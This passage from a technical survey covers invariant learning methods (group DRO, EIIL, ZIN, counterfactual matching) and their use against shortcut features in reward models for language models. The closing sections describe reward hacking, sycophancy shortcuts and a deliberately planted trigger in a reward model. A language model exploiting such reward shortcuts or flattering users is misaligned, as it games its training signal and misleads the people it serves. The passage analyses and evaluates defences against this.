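| Environments inferred from mistakes | Yes | Often for validation | No | No | No | ERM relies on the unstable feature |
| Environments inferred from side information | Yes | No | Side information instead | No | No | How the side information relates to the label |
| Matching counterfactual pairs | Yes | No | No | A few | No | Nothing that differs within a pair causes the label |
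| Choosing among trained predictors | Yes | No | Optional | No | A few | Optional, to shorten the list of candidates |

### Scarce combinations

The conditional independence penalty needs both colours for each label in every batch, however many attribute labels the dataset has. With balanced labels and 85% agreement between colour and label, a batch of 64 contains on average about 5 green digits with label 1. At 98% agreement, the average falls to 0.64. About half of all batches then contain no green digits with label 1, and only 22% contain both rare combinations, green with label 1 and red with label 0. In the other 78%, the program can't compute the penalty for at least one label.

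A batch of 1,024 would contain about ten examples of each rare combination. Another solution is to draw equally from all four combinations, but this repeats the rare examples many times. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) describes the problem in Waterbirds, which has 4,795 bird photographs but only 56 training examples of waterbirds on land. With equal sampling, each of those 56 would appear about 21 times in every 4,795 draws, and a network could memorise them.

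Reweighting has the same difficulty when few examples break the link between colour and label. Weights that make colour and label independent reduce the effective sample size to about half the actual size when the two agree in 85% of examples, and to 8% when they agree in 98%. At 98%, each rare example counts 49 times as much as a common one. If nobody knows which images contain the rare pairs, annotators would have to record the colours of about 1,300 randomly chosen images to find 100 of each rare pair at 85% agreement, and 10,000 at 98%.

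If colour and label agree in every example, annotation doesn't help, because the data contain no red digits with label 0 to compare with the green ones. Someone has to create the missing combinations, for example by recolouring digits.

### Group labels for training and validation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the worst group's loss, uses attribute labels without testing for independence:

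$$\min_f\ \max_g\ R^g(f)$$

Group DRO gives more weight during training to groups with higher losses, so its result depends on how the analyst defines the groups. If the groups are the two training environments of Colored MNIST, group DRO selects the colour rule. If they are the four combinations of label and colour, the colour rule gets every example in two groups wrong, while the shape rule has an error rate of 25% in each group. Group DRO then selects the shape rule, and the analyst doesn't need to know whether the label causes the image or vice versa.

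On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues report worst-group accuracy of 84.6% for group DRO and 60.3% for ERM. Average accuracy was 96.6% for group DRO and 97.3% for ERM, so an analyst who chose by average accuracy would pick ERM. For this reason, some methods that need no attribute labels in training still need them for validation.

Just Train Twice, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains an ordinary model, then trains a second model with extra weight on the examples that the first got wrong. Creager and colleagues point out that choosing that weight requires a validation set with group labels.

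In Colored MNIST, for example, suppose the first model uses only colour, so its mistakes are the 15% of training images whose colour disagrees with the label. If each mistake counts 5.7 times as much as a correctly classified image, colour carries no information about the label in the weighted data. The shape rule is less accurate than the colour rule if the weight is below 1.9, and less accurate than the reversed colour rule if it is above 17. Ordinary validation accuracy is highest when the second model still follows colour, so it doesn't help the analyst find the right range.

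Last-layer retraining needs attribute labels for fewer examples. The analyst trains a network in the ordinary way, then refits only its last layer on a small set with equal numbers of each label-attribute combination. In a balanced set of 400 Colored MNIST images, colour does not predict the label, so using it would not help the refitted layer. A small set can be enough because the last layer has far fewer parameters than the whole network. The images should not come from the original training set, because the network may have memorised the labels in that set.

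The analyst also needs some group-labelled examples to choose settings such as the strength of weight decay, and accuracy estimates for small groups are imprecise. For example, 80% accuracy on 100 examples has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Last-layer retraining also fails if the network never learned the stable feature, because the last layer can only reweight what the earlier layers compute.

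### Noisy, proxy and unrecorded attributes

If annotators record 10% of the colours in Colored MNIST wrongly, at random, a predictor that uses only shape still passes the conditional test, because random mistakes can't make shape depend on the recorded colour within a label. However, the penalty on the colour rule shrinks, because each recorded colour group now contains some digits of the other colour. When colour agrees with the label 85% of the time, the penalty falls from 1.77 to about 1.05. The analyst can compensate with a larger λ.

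The same error rate does much more damage when some combinations of label and colour are rare. When colour agrees with the label 98% of the time, about 84% of the label-1 digits that annotators record as green are really red, and the penalty on the colour rule falls to about 0.27. So even if a sample seems to contain enough rare examples, most of them may be mislabelled common ones.

If errors in the attribute labels depend on the input, training can remove the wrong feature. For example, when annotators sometimes guess a digit's colour from its shape, the recorded colour depends on shape even among digits with the same label, so the penalty discourages the model from using shape. Filling in missing attributes with another model's predictions carries the same risk.

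A proxy can cause this problem even when it is recorded accurately. The star ratings that Veitch and colleagues used as a proxy for sentiment may also reflect product quality, so a penalty based on them could discourage a predictor from using information about quality.

An independence penalty can target only recorded attributes. At best, it reduces reliance on an unrecorded attribute indirectly. For example, when Kavak and colleagues penalised dependence on one coordinate of a shape's position, the network also became less sensitive to the other coordinate. Environment labels are often easier to get, because a dataset may already record the hospital, device or date. Creager and colleagues note that even when such metadata are abundant, it is unclear how best to define environments from them. They propose inferring environments from the examples.

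### Inferring environments from a model's mistakes

Their method, Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM, and hold it fixed.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
3. Train a new predictor on the inferred environments with IRM or group DRO.

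The IRMv1 penalty measures how sensitive the loss is to scaling a model's outputs. Scaling them up reduces the logistic loss on examples the model gets right and increases it on those it gets wrong. The second step therefore maximises the penalty by separating the examples the reference model gets right from those it gets wrong.

If its reference model uses only colour, EIIL divides Colored MNIST into images whose colour agrees with the label and images whose colour disagrees. Colour is therefore right 100% of the time in one environment and 0% in the other, a much stronger contrast than the 90% and 80% in the original environments. Shape is right 75% of the time in both inferred environments. Creager and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 68.4% for EIIL, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for ERM. The gap between EIIL and IRM is about the size of the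 variation between runs, but EIIL had no environment labels.

EIIL also improved worst-group accuracy on less artificial data. On Waterbirds it reached 78.7%, 18 points above ERM and 6 below group DRO with true group labels. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments with human toxicity ratings, it reached 67.0%, compared with 61.6% for ERM and 69.8% for group DRO. However, the experimenters tuned every method on CivilComments by worst-group validation accuracy, so EIIL still needed group labels for validation.

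The method depends on what the reference model learned. Creager and colleagues varied the label noise in Colored MNIST while leaving the colours equally reliable:

| Wrong labels | Result |
|---|---|
| More than 20% | EIIL matches or beats IRM |
| 10% to 20% | EIIL is worse than IRM but better than ERM |
| Less than 10% | ERM does well and EIIL fails |

When few labels are wrong, shape predicts the label better than colour does, so ERM learns shape. Its mistakes then separate the images by whether shape agrees with the label, and the invariant learner drops shape because it now looks unstable. EIIL did well at every noise level when the experimenters supplied a reference model that used only colour, but this requires knowing the shortcut in advance. On Waterbirds, a partly trained reference model worked better than a fully trained one, perhaps because networks learn easy features such as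 background colour first.

### Why pooled data are not enough

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this dependence on assumptions is unavoidable. In their example, two different processes produce the same pooled data:

- Shape is stable and agrees with the label 75% of the time. Colour agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- Colour is stable and agrees with the label 85% of the time. Shape agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

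If the environments are the same size, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85% in both pooled datasets. Shape and colour are also independent given the label, so each combination of shape, colour and label has the same frequency in both. An algorithm that receives only the pooled data must therefore treat the two datasets alike, and can't learn to ignore colour in one and shape in the other.

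Lin and colleagues confirmed this with images. They reversed the unstable feature at test time and measured accuracy in percent:

| Method | Environment labels | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM with only the stable feature | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL used shape in both cases. It succeeds on ordinary Colored MNIST because the feature ERM relies on more there happens to be the unstable one. The general theorem is that any pooled distribution with an unstable feature could also have come from a process with different stable features.

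Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, give an even simpler example. They study the classification of graphs, such as molecules, where a stable part and an unstable part of each graph both predict the label. In one environment the stable part is wrong 20% of the time and the unstable part 10%, which they write as (0.2, 0.1). In the other, the rates are (0.2, 0.3). If the two parts make their mistakes independently and the environments are equally large, the shares are:

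| Which part is wrong | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.3) | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72% | 56% | 64% |
| Stable part only | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Unstable part only | 8% | 24% | 16% |
| Both | 2% | 6% | 4% |

Both parts have a pooled error rate of 20%. Swapping their names would leave every number in the last column unchanged, so the pooled data contain no evidence about which part is stable. A rule such as "drop the stronger feature" doesn't help, because the two are equally strong. With environment labels, we can identify the stable part because its error rate stays at 20% while the other's goes from 10% to 30%.

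Chen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming what they call variation consistency. They explain it as requiring the unstable part to be either the stronger predictor in every environment or the weaker one in every environment. Their formal statement requires only that the two strengths differ in each environment. The example above already meets that condition, so the consistent ordering is needed to exclude it.

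Knowing that the same feature is the stronger predictor in every environment does not by itself resolve the counterexample from Lin and colleagues, although Chen and colleagues say it does. In that example, colour is the stronger predictor in every environment of both processes, and the pooled data are still identical. The analyst also needs to know whether the stronger feature is the stable one. Chen and colleagues' method, GALA, gets this information from an assistant model, which must be sensitive to changes between environments. GALA separates the graphs that the assistant classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, then looks for the part that graphs with the same label share across the two sets. Like EIIL, it therefore depends on a model that relies on the right shortcut.

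### Side information that restores identification

The impossibility theorem does not apply if the data include something besides inputs and labels. Lin and colleagues use side information A, such as the time or place at which someone took a photograph. Their method, ZIN, learns a function ρ that assigns each example to one of K environments on the basis of A alone:

$$\min_{\phi,w}\ \max_{\rho,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ R(w\circ\phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(w\circ\phi)-R_k(w_k\circ\phi)\big]$$

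$R_k$ is the loss in inferred environment k. Each bracket measures how much a separate classifier $w_k$ for that environment would improve on the common classifier w. The function ρ is trained to divide the data so that this improvement is as large as possible, while φ is trained to keep it small by dropping features whose link to the label changes between environments.

Side information must meet two conditions. Let $X_v$ be the stable features, $X_s^k$ any single unstable feature, and H(Y | ·) the lowest achievable loss when predicting the label Y from the quantities after the bar.

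- For every ρ, $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(A))=H(Y\mid X_v)$. Once we know the stable features, the side information must add nothing about the label.
- For each unstable feature there is some ρ and some C > 0 for which $H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(A))\ge C$. Some division of the data by A must reveal that the feature is unstable.

Using the label itself as A violates the requirement that A add nothing. If ρ puts all examples with label 1 in one environment and the rest in another, no feature of the image has a stable relationship with the label. A also cannot be a direct cause or a direct effect of the label. Nor can it identify individual training examples, because ρ could then assign them to environments by label. Lin and colleagues count EIIL as a violation because it chooses a separate assignment for each example.

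Under further assumptions, such as a flexible enough classifier, they prove that ZIN selects exactly the stable features if the two conditions hold, and that each condition is necessary. The proofs cover choosing from a list of features and, in an extension, linear representations, but not general neural networks.

Side information can help even if it identifies the original environments imperfectly. In the pooling example, suppose the date of an example indicates the right environment 80% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the graph or its label. When the data are divided by date, the unstable part has error rates of 14% and 26% in the two groups, while the stable part has an error rate of 20% in both. The difference between groups is smaller than with true environment labels, but it makes the two parts distinguishable again.

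In a simulation where the unstable correlation changed over time, ZIN used only the time and did almost as well as IRM with the true environments. When that correlation was 0.999 in the first half of the period and 0.7 in the second, and the stable feature predicted the label correctly in 90% of cases, worst-case accuracy was 85.4% for ZIN, 85.5% for IRM, 57.3% for ERM, and 16.8% for EIIL.

Annotations of other attributes can also serve as side information. Lin and colleagues trained networks to detect smiles in CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, after selecting images so that smiling correlated with gender. They withheld the gender label from ZIN but supplied up to seven other annotations, including youth, blond hair and glasses:

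| Method | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 47.6% |
| EIIL | 50.5% |
| ZIN with one annotation | 47.6% |
| ZIN with four | 63.5% |
| ZIN with seven | 67.3% |
| IRM with gender labels | 75.0% |

Seven related annotations recovered about 70% of the gain from knowing gender. One of them, high cheekbones, may violate the theory's assumptions, because smiling raises the cheeks and the annotation could be an effect of the label.

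A poor choice of side information reduced ZIN's accuracy in an experiment with satellite data. The task was to recognise types of land cover in Africa after training on other continents. ZIN scored 66.1% with location as side information and 62.5% with climate, compared with 58.3% for ERM. Climate helps to predict what grows in a place, so it gives the predictor information about the label. An analyst can't directly test whether side information meets ZIN's condition, because the condition refers to the stable features that the method is meant to find. Chen and colleagues make the same objection and add that suitable side information is often unavailable for graphs.

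### How many counterfactual pairs are enough

Pairs of inputs that should get the same prediction provide more direct information. Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, show that a linear predictor may need very few of them. If δ is the difference between the two inputs in a pair and θ holds the predictor's weights, the predictions match when

$$\theta^\top\delta=0.$$

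If a predictor has weights on shape, colour and brightness, a pair that differs by 1 unit in colour and 2 in brightness means that the colour weight plus twice the brightness weight must equal zero. Weights of 2 on colour and −1 on brightness satisfy this condition. A second pair that differs by 2 in colour and 1 in brightness rules out those weights, and the two conditions force both weights to zero. A third pair that differs by 3 in each adds no constraint, because its difference is the sum of the other two.

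In general, a linear predictor needs as many exact pairs as there are unstable dimensions, and the differences within the pairs must be linearly independent. In a simulation with 20 unstable dimensions, 20 exact pairs were enough for the best possible accuracy. IRM needs more than 20 environments in the comparable linear theory, and a pair is far smaller than an environment. But each pair must be guaranteed to differ only in irrelevant ways. A linear predictor that gives the same output for both members of every pair will ignore the unstable dimensions on all inputs, but a flexible network could do the same on those 20 pairs and still rely on an unstable feature such as colour for other images.

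Real pairs are rarely exact. If an editor who changes the colour also changes the shape a little each time, every additional pair rules out another combination of features, until the predictor has none left to use. To avoid this, Bai and colleagues' method, Noisy Counterfactual Matching (NCM), finds the r directions in which the pairs differ most and makes the predictor ignore only those. If r is too small, some unstable features remain, and if it is too large, the predictor loses useful ones. In the simulation, small errors in the pairs did little harm, but large ones lowered accuracy.

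How an analyst gets the pairs depends on what the analyst knows. An expert who can name the irrelevant feature can edit it, for example by replacing the background of a photograph. Someone who knows only that two microscopes should give equivalent images can image the same specimen with both, without knowing how the images differ. This second approach can handle attributes that nobody thought to record. Bai and colleagues consider the problem infeasible without any such knowledge.

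They tested NCM on features from CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and text, which they kept frozen. They chose all settings on data like the training data. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Method | Colored MNIST, test | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.3 | 78.1 |
| IRM | 11.8 | 70.7 |
| Group DRO | 12.7 | 68.4 |
| LISA | 69.3 | 72.2 |
| NCM, nearest neighbours as pairs | 64.9 | 52.1 |
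| NCM, constructed pairs | 69.3 | 81.2 |

LISA trains on blends of examples that share a label or a domain. It ties with NCM on Colored MNIST, although Bai and colleagues say that NCM consistently beats all the other methods. On Waterbirds, NCM leads ERM by 3 points. Group DRO does far worse on Waterbirds here than in the comparison by Creager and colleagues, so these rankings depend a lot on the setup. Using an image's nearest neighbour as its pair works for digits, which look much alike, but not for birds, because the neighbour usually differs in relevant ways as well as irrelevant ones.

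The Colored MNIST results also support the idea behind last-layer retraining. ERM and NCM used the same frozen features, and NCM reached 69.3%, so those features contained information about the digit's shape. ERM failed because its last layer relied on colour.

### When a few target labels help

An analyst who can label some examples from the new environment may not need to decide in advance which features are stable. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for linear regression. The analyst has plenty of data from the old environment, uses causal knowledge to select several sets of features, and trains one predictor on each set. The labels from the new environment then help to choose among the predictors.

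The procedure splits the target examples into two halves. It fits a regression to one half and discards every old predictor whose outputs differ too much from the regression's. If none are left, it uses the new regression to avoid relying on old data that no longer apply. Otherwise, it uses the other half to combine the remaining predictors and discards those that differ too much from the combination. It repeats these last two steps until it has no more predictors to discard or none are left.

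Let d be the number of features, M the number of predictors that survive the first comparison, and Δ the smallest gap in target error between the best predictor and any other. If old data are unlimited and the best predictor's own excess error is small, the procedure does as well as the best predictor once the number of target labels n satisfies

$$n\ \gtrsim\ \max\left\{\frac{\log M}{\Delta},\ d\log d\right\}.$$

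The symbol ≳ means that the formula omits constant factors, so it shows how the requirement grows but not the exact number of labels. A regression trained only on target examples needs on the order of d/ε labels to come within ε of the lowest possible error. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 labels for d = 10 features and ε = 0.01. Choosing between two predictors with a gap of 0.1 would take about 7, but the method needs at least d log d labels, which raises this to 23. Choosing between old predictors saves labels only if one of them is already within 0.01 of the lowest possible error.

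A matching lower bound shows that causal knowledge can't always help. Even with unlimited old data, if there are two candidates and fewer than about 1/Δ target labels, every algorithm has an excess error of at least Δ/8 on some problems, with a probability that does not shrink to zero. When the gap is small, the analyst can't tell which candidate is better, but choosing the wrong one adds little error.

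A toy model of skin cancer illustrates the effect of the gap. The predictor can use two causes of the disease and two symptoms. Between the old and new populations, both causes and one symptom shift by an amount t, while the other symptom keeps its relationship to the disease. The expected squared errors are:

| Features used | Error | At t = 1 | At t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
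| Both causes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Using all four features is best for shifts below about 1.22, and dropping the unstable symptom is best above that. Using only the causes is never best. Two old environments that differ only in one of the causes can't reveal this. Invariant causal prediction would return only that cause, while IRM, V-REx and group DRO would select the predictor with all four features. The error of both choices grows without limit as t increases.

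Kostin and colleagues simulated this model with four and eight target labels. For small shifts, the procedure kept all four features whichever candidate feature sets it was given. For large shifts, it found the best stable predictor even when every possible feature set was a candidate, so causal knowledge was hardly necessary. For medium shifts, four labels were too few to exclude bad candidates, and error tended to be higher when there were more candidates. Eight labels largely fixed this. In this example, causal knowledge was most useful for medium shifts with very few labels.

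Knowledge also becomes more valuable as the number of features grows. With 20 features there are about a million possible sets. If M is the number of candidate sets, log M is then 20 times as large as it is with two candidates, unless the first comparison eliminates most of them. In an experiment on gene activity, invariant causal prediction accepted no set of genes, so Kostin and colleagues had to start from all 512 subsets of nine genes. Their theory covers only linear regression with squared error, so it doesn't establish how many target labels a network that classifies images or text would need.

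## Counterfactual invariance in reward models for language models

Developers of language models often collect labels by showing an annotator two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. If annotators tend to pick longer responses, the reward model can use length as a shortcut, as a classifier can use colour in Colored MNIST. The damage can be greater here because the language model can learn to produce whatever raises the score. This is called reward hacking.

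### From comparisons to scores

Let r(q, a) be the reward for response a to prompt q. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that an annotator prefers $a_1$ to $a_2$:

$$P(a_1\succ a_2\mid q)=\frac{e^{r(q,a_1)}}{e^{r(q,a_1)}+e^{r(q,a_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(q,a_1)-r(q,a_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

A response that scores 1 point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88%. Training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(r(q,a_w)-r(q,a_l))$, where $a_w$ is the chosen response and $a_l$ the rejected one. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 points to the score of every response to one prompt leaves it unchanged.

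*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted the scores of 4,000 responses against their lengths and found a strong correlation. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) says that reward models still often score long responses highly, regardless of helpfulness. It also lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt as possible shortcuts. Agreement with the user is another possible shortcut, because annotators may prefer responses that flatter them.

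Part of the apparent length bias may come from how researchers measure it. Reber and colleagues have a language model rewrite each text to change an attribute, then rewrite the result to change it back, and they compare the two rewrites. In one example, the attribute was whether a text started with a vowel, and only texts that did contained typos. One such text scored −7.6, and both rewrites scored −5.6. Starting with a vowel seems to lower the score by 2 points if the original is compared with the first rewrite, but comparing the two rewrites shows no effect, because the language model had corrected the typos. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive comparisons.

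### A causal graph for preferences

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply counterfactual invariance to reward models. In their graph, the input X is the prompt and response together, Z is an attribute such as length, R is the true reward and L is the annotator's choice. The text determines R, and R influences L. An arrow from Z straight to L represents annotator bias. The paths between Z and $X_Z^\perp$, the part of the text that Z does not affect, are

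$$X_Z^\perp\to R\to L\leftarrow Z\qquad\text{and}\qquad X_Z^\perp\to R\leftarrow X_{L\wedge Z}\leftarrow Z,$$

where $X_{L\wedge Z}$ is the part of the text that Z affects and that also influences the choice. Colliders block both paths, so an invariant reward model must satisfy the marginal condition f(X) ⊥ Z. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is necessary but not sufficient.

To enforce it, they sort responses into bins by length and add the MMD between the rewards in each pair of bins:

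$$-E\big[\log\sigma(r(q,a_w)-r(q,a_l))\big]+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\text{MMD}(P_m(r),P_{m'}(r))$$

$P_m(r)$ is the distribution of rewards in bin m. They also test a conditional version that applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses. Their causal graph does not imply this version, because L is a collider between content and length.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so a reward model can pass the marginal test while ranking responses purely by length. Suppose that response lengths are normally distributed and vary as much between prompts as within them. Let the reward be a response's length minus twice the average length for its prompt. Across all prompts, this reward is independent of length, but for any one prompt the longest response gets the highest reward. Subtracting the same amount from every response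 to a prompt leaves the reward differences unchanged, so the preference loss does not penalize it. Measuring rewards and lengths relative to the other responses to the same prompt would reveal the dependence on length.

### Whether the graph fits length

A longer response may be better because it contains more useful detail. The marginal condition can still hold then, but an invariant reward model has to ignore that extra detail, as with the helpful product reviews.

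A more serious problem arises if content also affects length. A complete answer usually takes more words than an incomplete one. Suppose 70% of long responses and 30% of short ones are complete, and a reward model gives 1 to complete responses and 0 to the rest. The average reward is then 0.7 for long responses and 0.3 for short ones, so the marginal penalty penalizes the reward model even though padding a response would never change its score. The same happens if one of the language models that wrote the responses is both more accurate and more verbose. In both cases, $X_Z^\perp$ and Z are linked by something other than the listed paths, so the condition no longer follows.

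The arrow from Z to L also requires a judgement about what counts as bias. An annotator who picks the longer response without reading it closely has made a mistake, but another may prefer it because they enjoy a fuller explanation. Both annotators produce the same preference data. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues say that "true" causality in their paper means what the user believes to be true, which leaves that judgement to whoever trains the model.

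Removing length bias can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports overcorrection in reward models that their developers had trained to avoid length bias.

### Results of the MMD penalty

Wang and colleagues trained reward models and then used them to train language models based on Llama-3 8B. The table gives their results. Concept bias measures how much a word such as "food" shifts a model's judgement of whether a review is positive, and the average is of the absolute values for nine concepts. Lower values are better for every measure except accuracy.

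| Measure | No penalty | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic test prompts | 92.67% | 62.64% | 19.78% |
| Average concept bias | 14.0 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Accuracy on film reviews with the concept | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| Discrimination score | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

The sycophancy test added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response with probability 80% and to the rejected one with probability 20%. The label therefore causes the attribute, as in Colored MNIST, so the conditional penalty fits this setup, and the marginal penalty would discourage even a perfect reward model. This may be why the conditional penalty did so much better here, even though the general graph implies the marginal one.

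The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper describes the measure in two ways. The experimenters drew 50 responses to each prompt. Under one description, a prompt counts if any of the 50 contains the phrase, and under the other, it counts only if all 50 do. If responses are independent and equally likely to contain the phrase on every prompt, a score of 19.78% means that about 0.4% of responses contain it under the first description, but about 97% under the second.

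The experiment is also a weak test of flattery. In the prompt template, the user suggests the correct answer and expresses doubt, so the reply "Yes, you are right" is true. The experiment measures whether training removes that phrase, and includes no users who are wrong.

Wang and colleagues report their length results as curves. Both penalties gave better combinations of response quality and length than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. In rankings of 50 responses to each prompt, stronger regularisation moved shorter responses up. Because these rankings compare responses to the same prompt, they are some evidence that the model did not just adjust its average reward for each prompt. But increasing the regularisation further could eventually make the model favour short responses too much.

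The concept test used reviews of restaurants, films and shoes, selected so that every positive review mentioned a chosen concept. The language model had to classify each review as "positive" or "negative". A reward model that prefers "positive" whenever a review mentions food, and "negative" otherwise, can fully satisfy the marginal condition, because each review appears with both answers, one scored high and one low, and the overall mix of scores is therefore the same with and without food. The conditional penalty can detect this bias because it is calculated separately for correct answers. It left less bias than the marginal penalty for eight of the nine concepts, but the marginal penalty also reduced bias for all nine, which this argument does not explain. On film reviews, the conditional penalty lowered accuracy to 57.6%, not far above chance, so the lower bias there is weak evidence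 of a better model.

The discrimination experiment used 35,567 conversations that mention demographic groups and sorted the groups into 60 bins, giving 1,770 pairs to compare. Both penalties lowered the average discrimination score, but the conditional penalty raised the score for implicit gender bias from 0.181 to 0.264. The general quality of responses, as judged by GPT-4o, changed little.

All of these results come from Wang and colleagues' own tests. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) left their method out of its comparison because the code was not public, but a competing group reran the MMD penalty while testing its own method, CausalRM.

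### Splitting the representation

CausalRM needs no record of length or any other attribute. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, divide the language model's representation of a prompt and response into a causal part of 128 numbers and a non-causal part of 512. Four components train together:

- A reward output uses only the causal part to predict preferences.
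- An adversary tries to predict preferences from the non-causal part, while the encoder learns to prevent this.
- A decoder reconstructs the original representation from both parts, so that the encoder cannot simply discard information.
- A penalty on each part limits how much information it carries.

This objective does not identify length as non-causal. If longer responses win more often, length helps to predict preferences, so the adversary pushes it out of the non-causal part even though it belongs there. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal part is identifiable under certain conditions on how the data vary, but acknowledge that recovering causes from preference data alone is still an open problem in general. Lin and colleagues' result points to the same difficulty, since which feature is stable cannot be determined from observed frequencies in pooled data.

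The method nevertheless reduced reliance on shortcuts in the experiments. For the length test, Yang and colleagues sorted correct solutions to maths problems into bins by length and computed the standard deviation of the bins' average rewards. For the sycophancy test, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in training, and to 30% of each at test time. The table also includes ODIN, which scores length and quality separately.

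| Reward model | Standard deviation across length bins | Accuracy with the prefix, familiar data | Accuracy with the prefix, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| ODIN | 0.12 | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| MMD penalty | 0.09 | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 0.03 | 70.6% | 61.2% |
| CausalRM without the adversary | 0.13 | 67.3% | 57.2% |

On familiar data, the planted prefix lowered the standard model's accuracy by 11.4 points compared with training and testing on clean data, and CausalRM's by only 1.7. Favouring responses with the prefix explains only part of the standard model's drop. If the experimenters added prefixes to the two responses independently, only 42% of test pairs have the prefix on just one response. A model that chose the response with the prefix in those pairs and kept its usual 70.6% accuracy in the rest would score 62%. The standard model scored 59.2%,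 so its judgement of the other pairs must also have become worse.

The prefix is a fixed phrase, like "Yes, you are right.", and it expresses no agreement with anything the user said. The length result is also less general than it looks. On these maths problems, the baseline models penalised long solutions, whereas the usual complaint is that reward models favour long responses. A small standard deviation means that average reward hardly varies with length among correct solutions, but lengthening a particular solution could still change its score.

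Yang and colleagues also report that the language model they trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of familiar maths problems, compared with 67.8% with the standard reward model and 72.5% with the best alternative. They ran these tests themselves, including the rerun of the MMD penalty. In that rerun, the penalty raised accuracy on familiar data from 59.2% to 67.1%, which supports Wang and colleagues' claim that it reduces reliance on a planted phrase.

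### Preferences that flip

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a student project at ETH Zürich, tests reward models by editing responses. A reward model is unstable on a pair of responses if it ranks them correctly but reverses its ranking after an edit that preserves their meaning and would not change a human's preference. Stability in this sense is a weaker requirement than counterfactual invariance, because scores can change a great deal without reversing the order.

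The project tested four reward models using paraphrases, added phrases that comment on a response's safety, and a trigger deliberately planted in one model's training data. The paraphrasing procedure searched for edits that reversed the ranking, and the evaluation kept only successful reversals. The results therefore show that such edits exist, but not how often ordinary rewording would have the same effect. Adding a warning that a response may be harmful also arguably changes the response's meaning.

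The project used a sparse autoencoder to detect the edits. This translates a network's activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. On one safety dataset, a classifier using these features recognised paraphrased pairs with 94.6% accuracy for a Llama-based reward model, compared with 50.9% using the raw activations. Correcting the rankings was harder. A learned adjustment to that reward model's scores restored 81.3% of the rankings reversed by added phrases, but only 20.5% of those reversed by paraphrases. These numbers also come only from the project's own tests. The weak result for paraphrases matters most here, because an independence penalty needs a recorded attribute and a paraphrase may change many small properties that nobody has recorded.

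### Training on counterfactual responses

Language models can also write counterfactual responses for training. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes methods that weaken the influence of spurious attributes from those that strengthen the influence of relevant ones. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), does both.

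Crome asks a language model which qualities matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy, and has it write a better or worse version of a response in one of those respects. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also places pairs of responses under an unrelated prompt and labels them as ties, since neither answers the question. For a difference Δ between the two rewards, the loss for a tie is

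$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is lowest at Δ = 0. (The paper's combined formula has the sign of this term reversed.)

Crome's main advantage over the MMD penalty is that it doesn't require a list of spurious attributes. But the tied pairs teach the reward model to ignore length only when both responses are irrelevant. A flexible network could learn to recognise irrelevant responses and still favour longer responses when they are relevant. The theory behind Crome also assumes that relevant qualities do not affect spurious attributes, although Srivastava and colleagues themselves give the example of clarity changing a response's length.

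In tests with Gemma-2-9B, a version of Crome that compares two responses directly reached 87.8% on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier augmentation method. Most of the gain came from safety and reasoning. With Bradley-Terry training, Crome was ahead of RRM overall but 3.3 points behind on difficult chat questions. The direct-comparison version was also more accurate than the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of meaning-preserving edit, none of which it had trained on.

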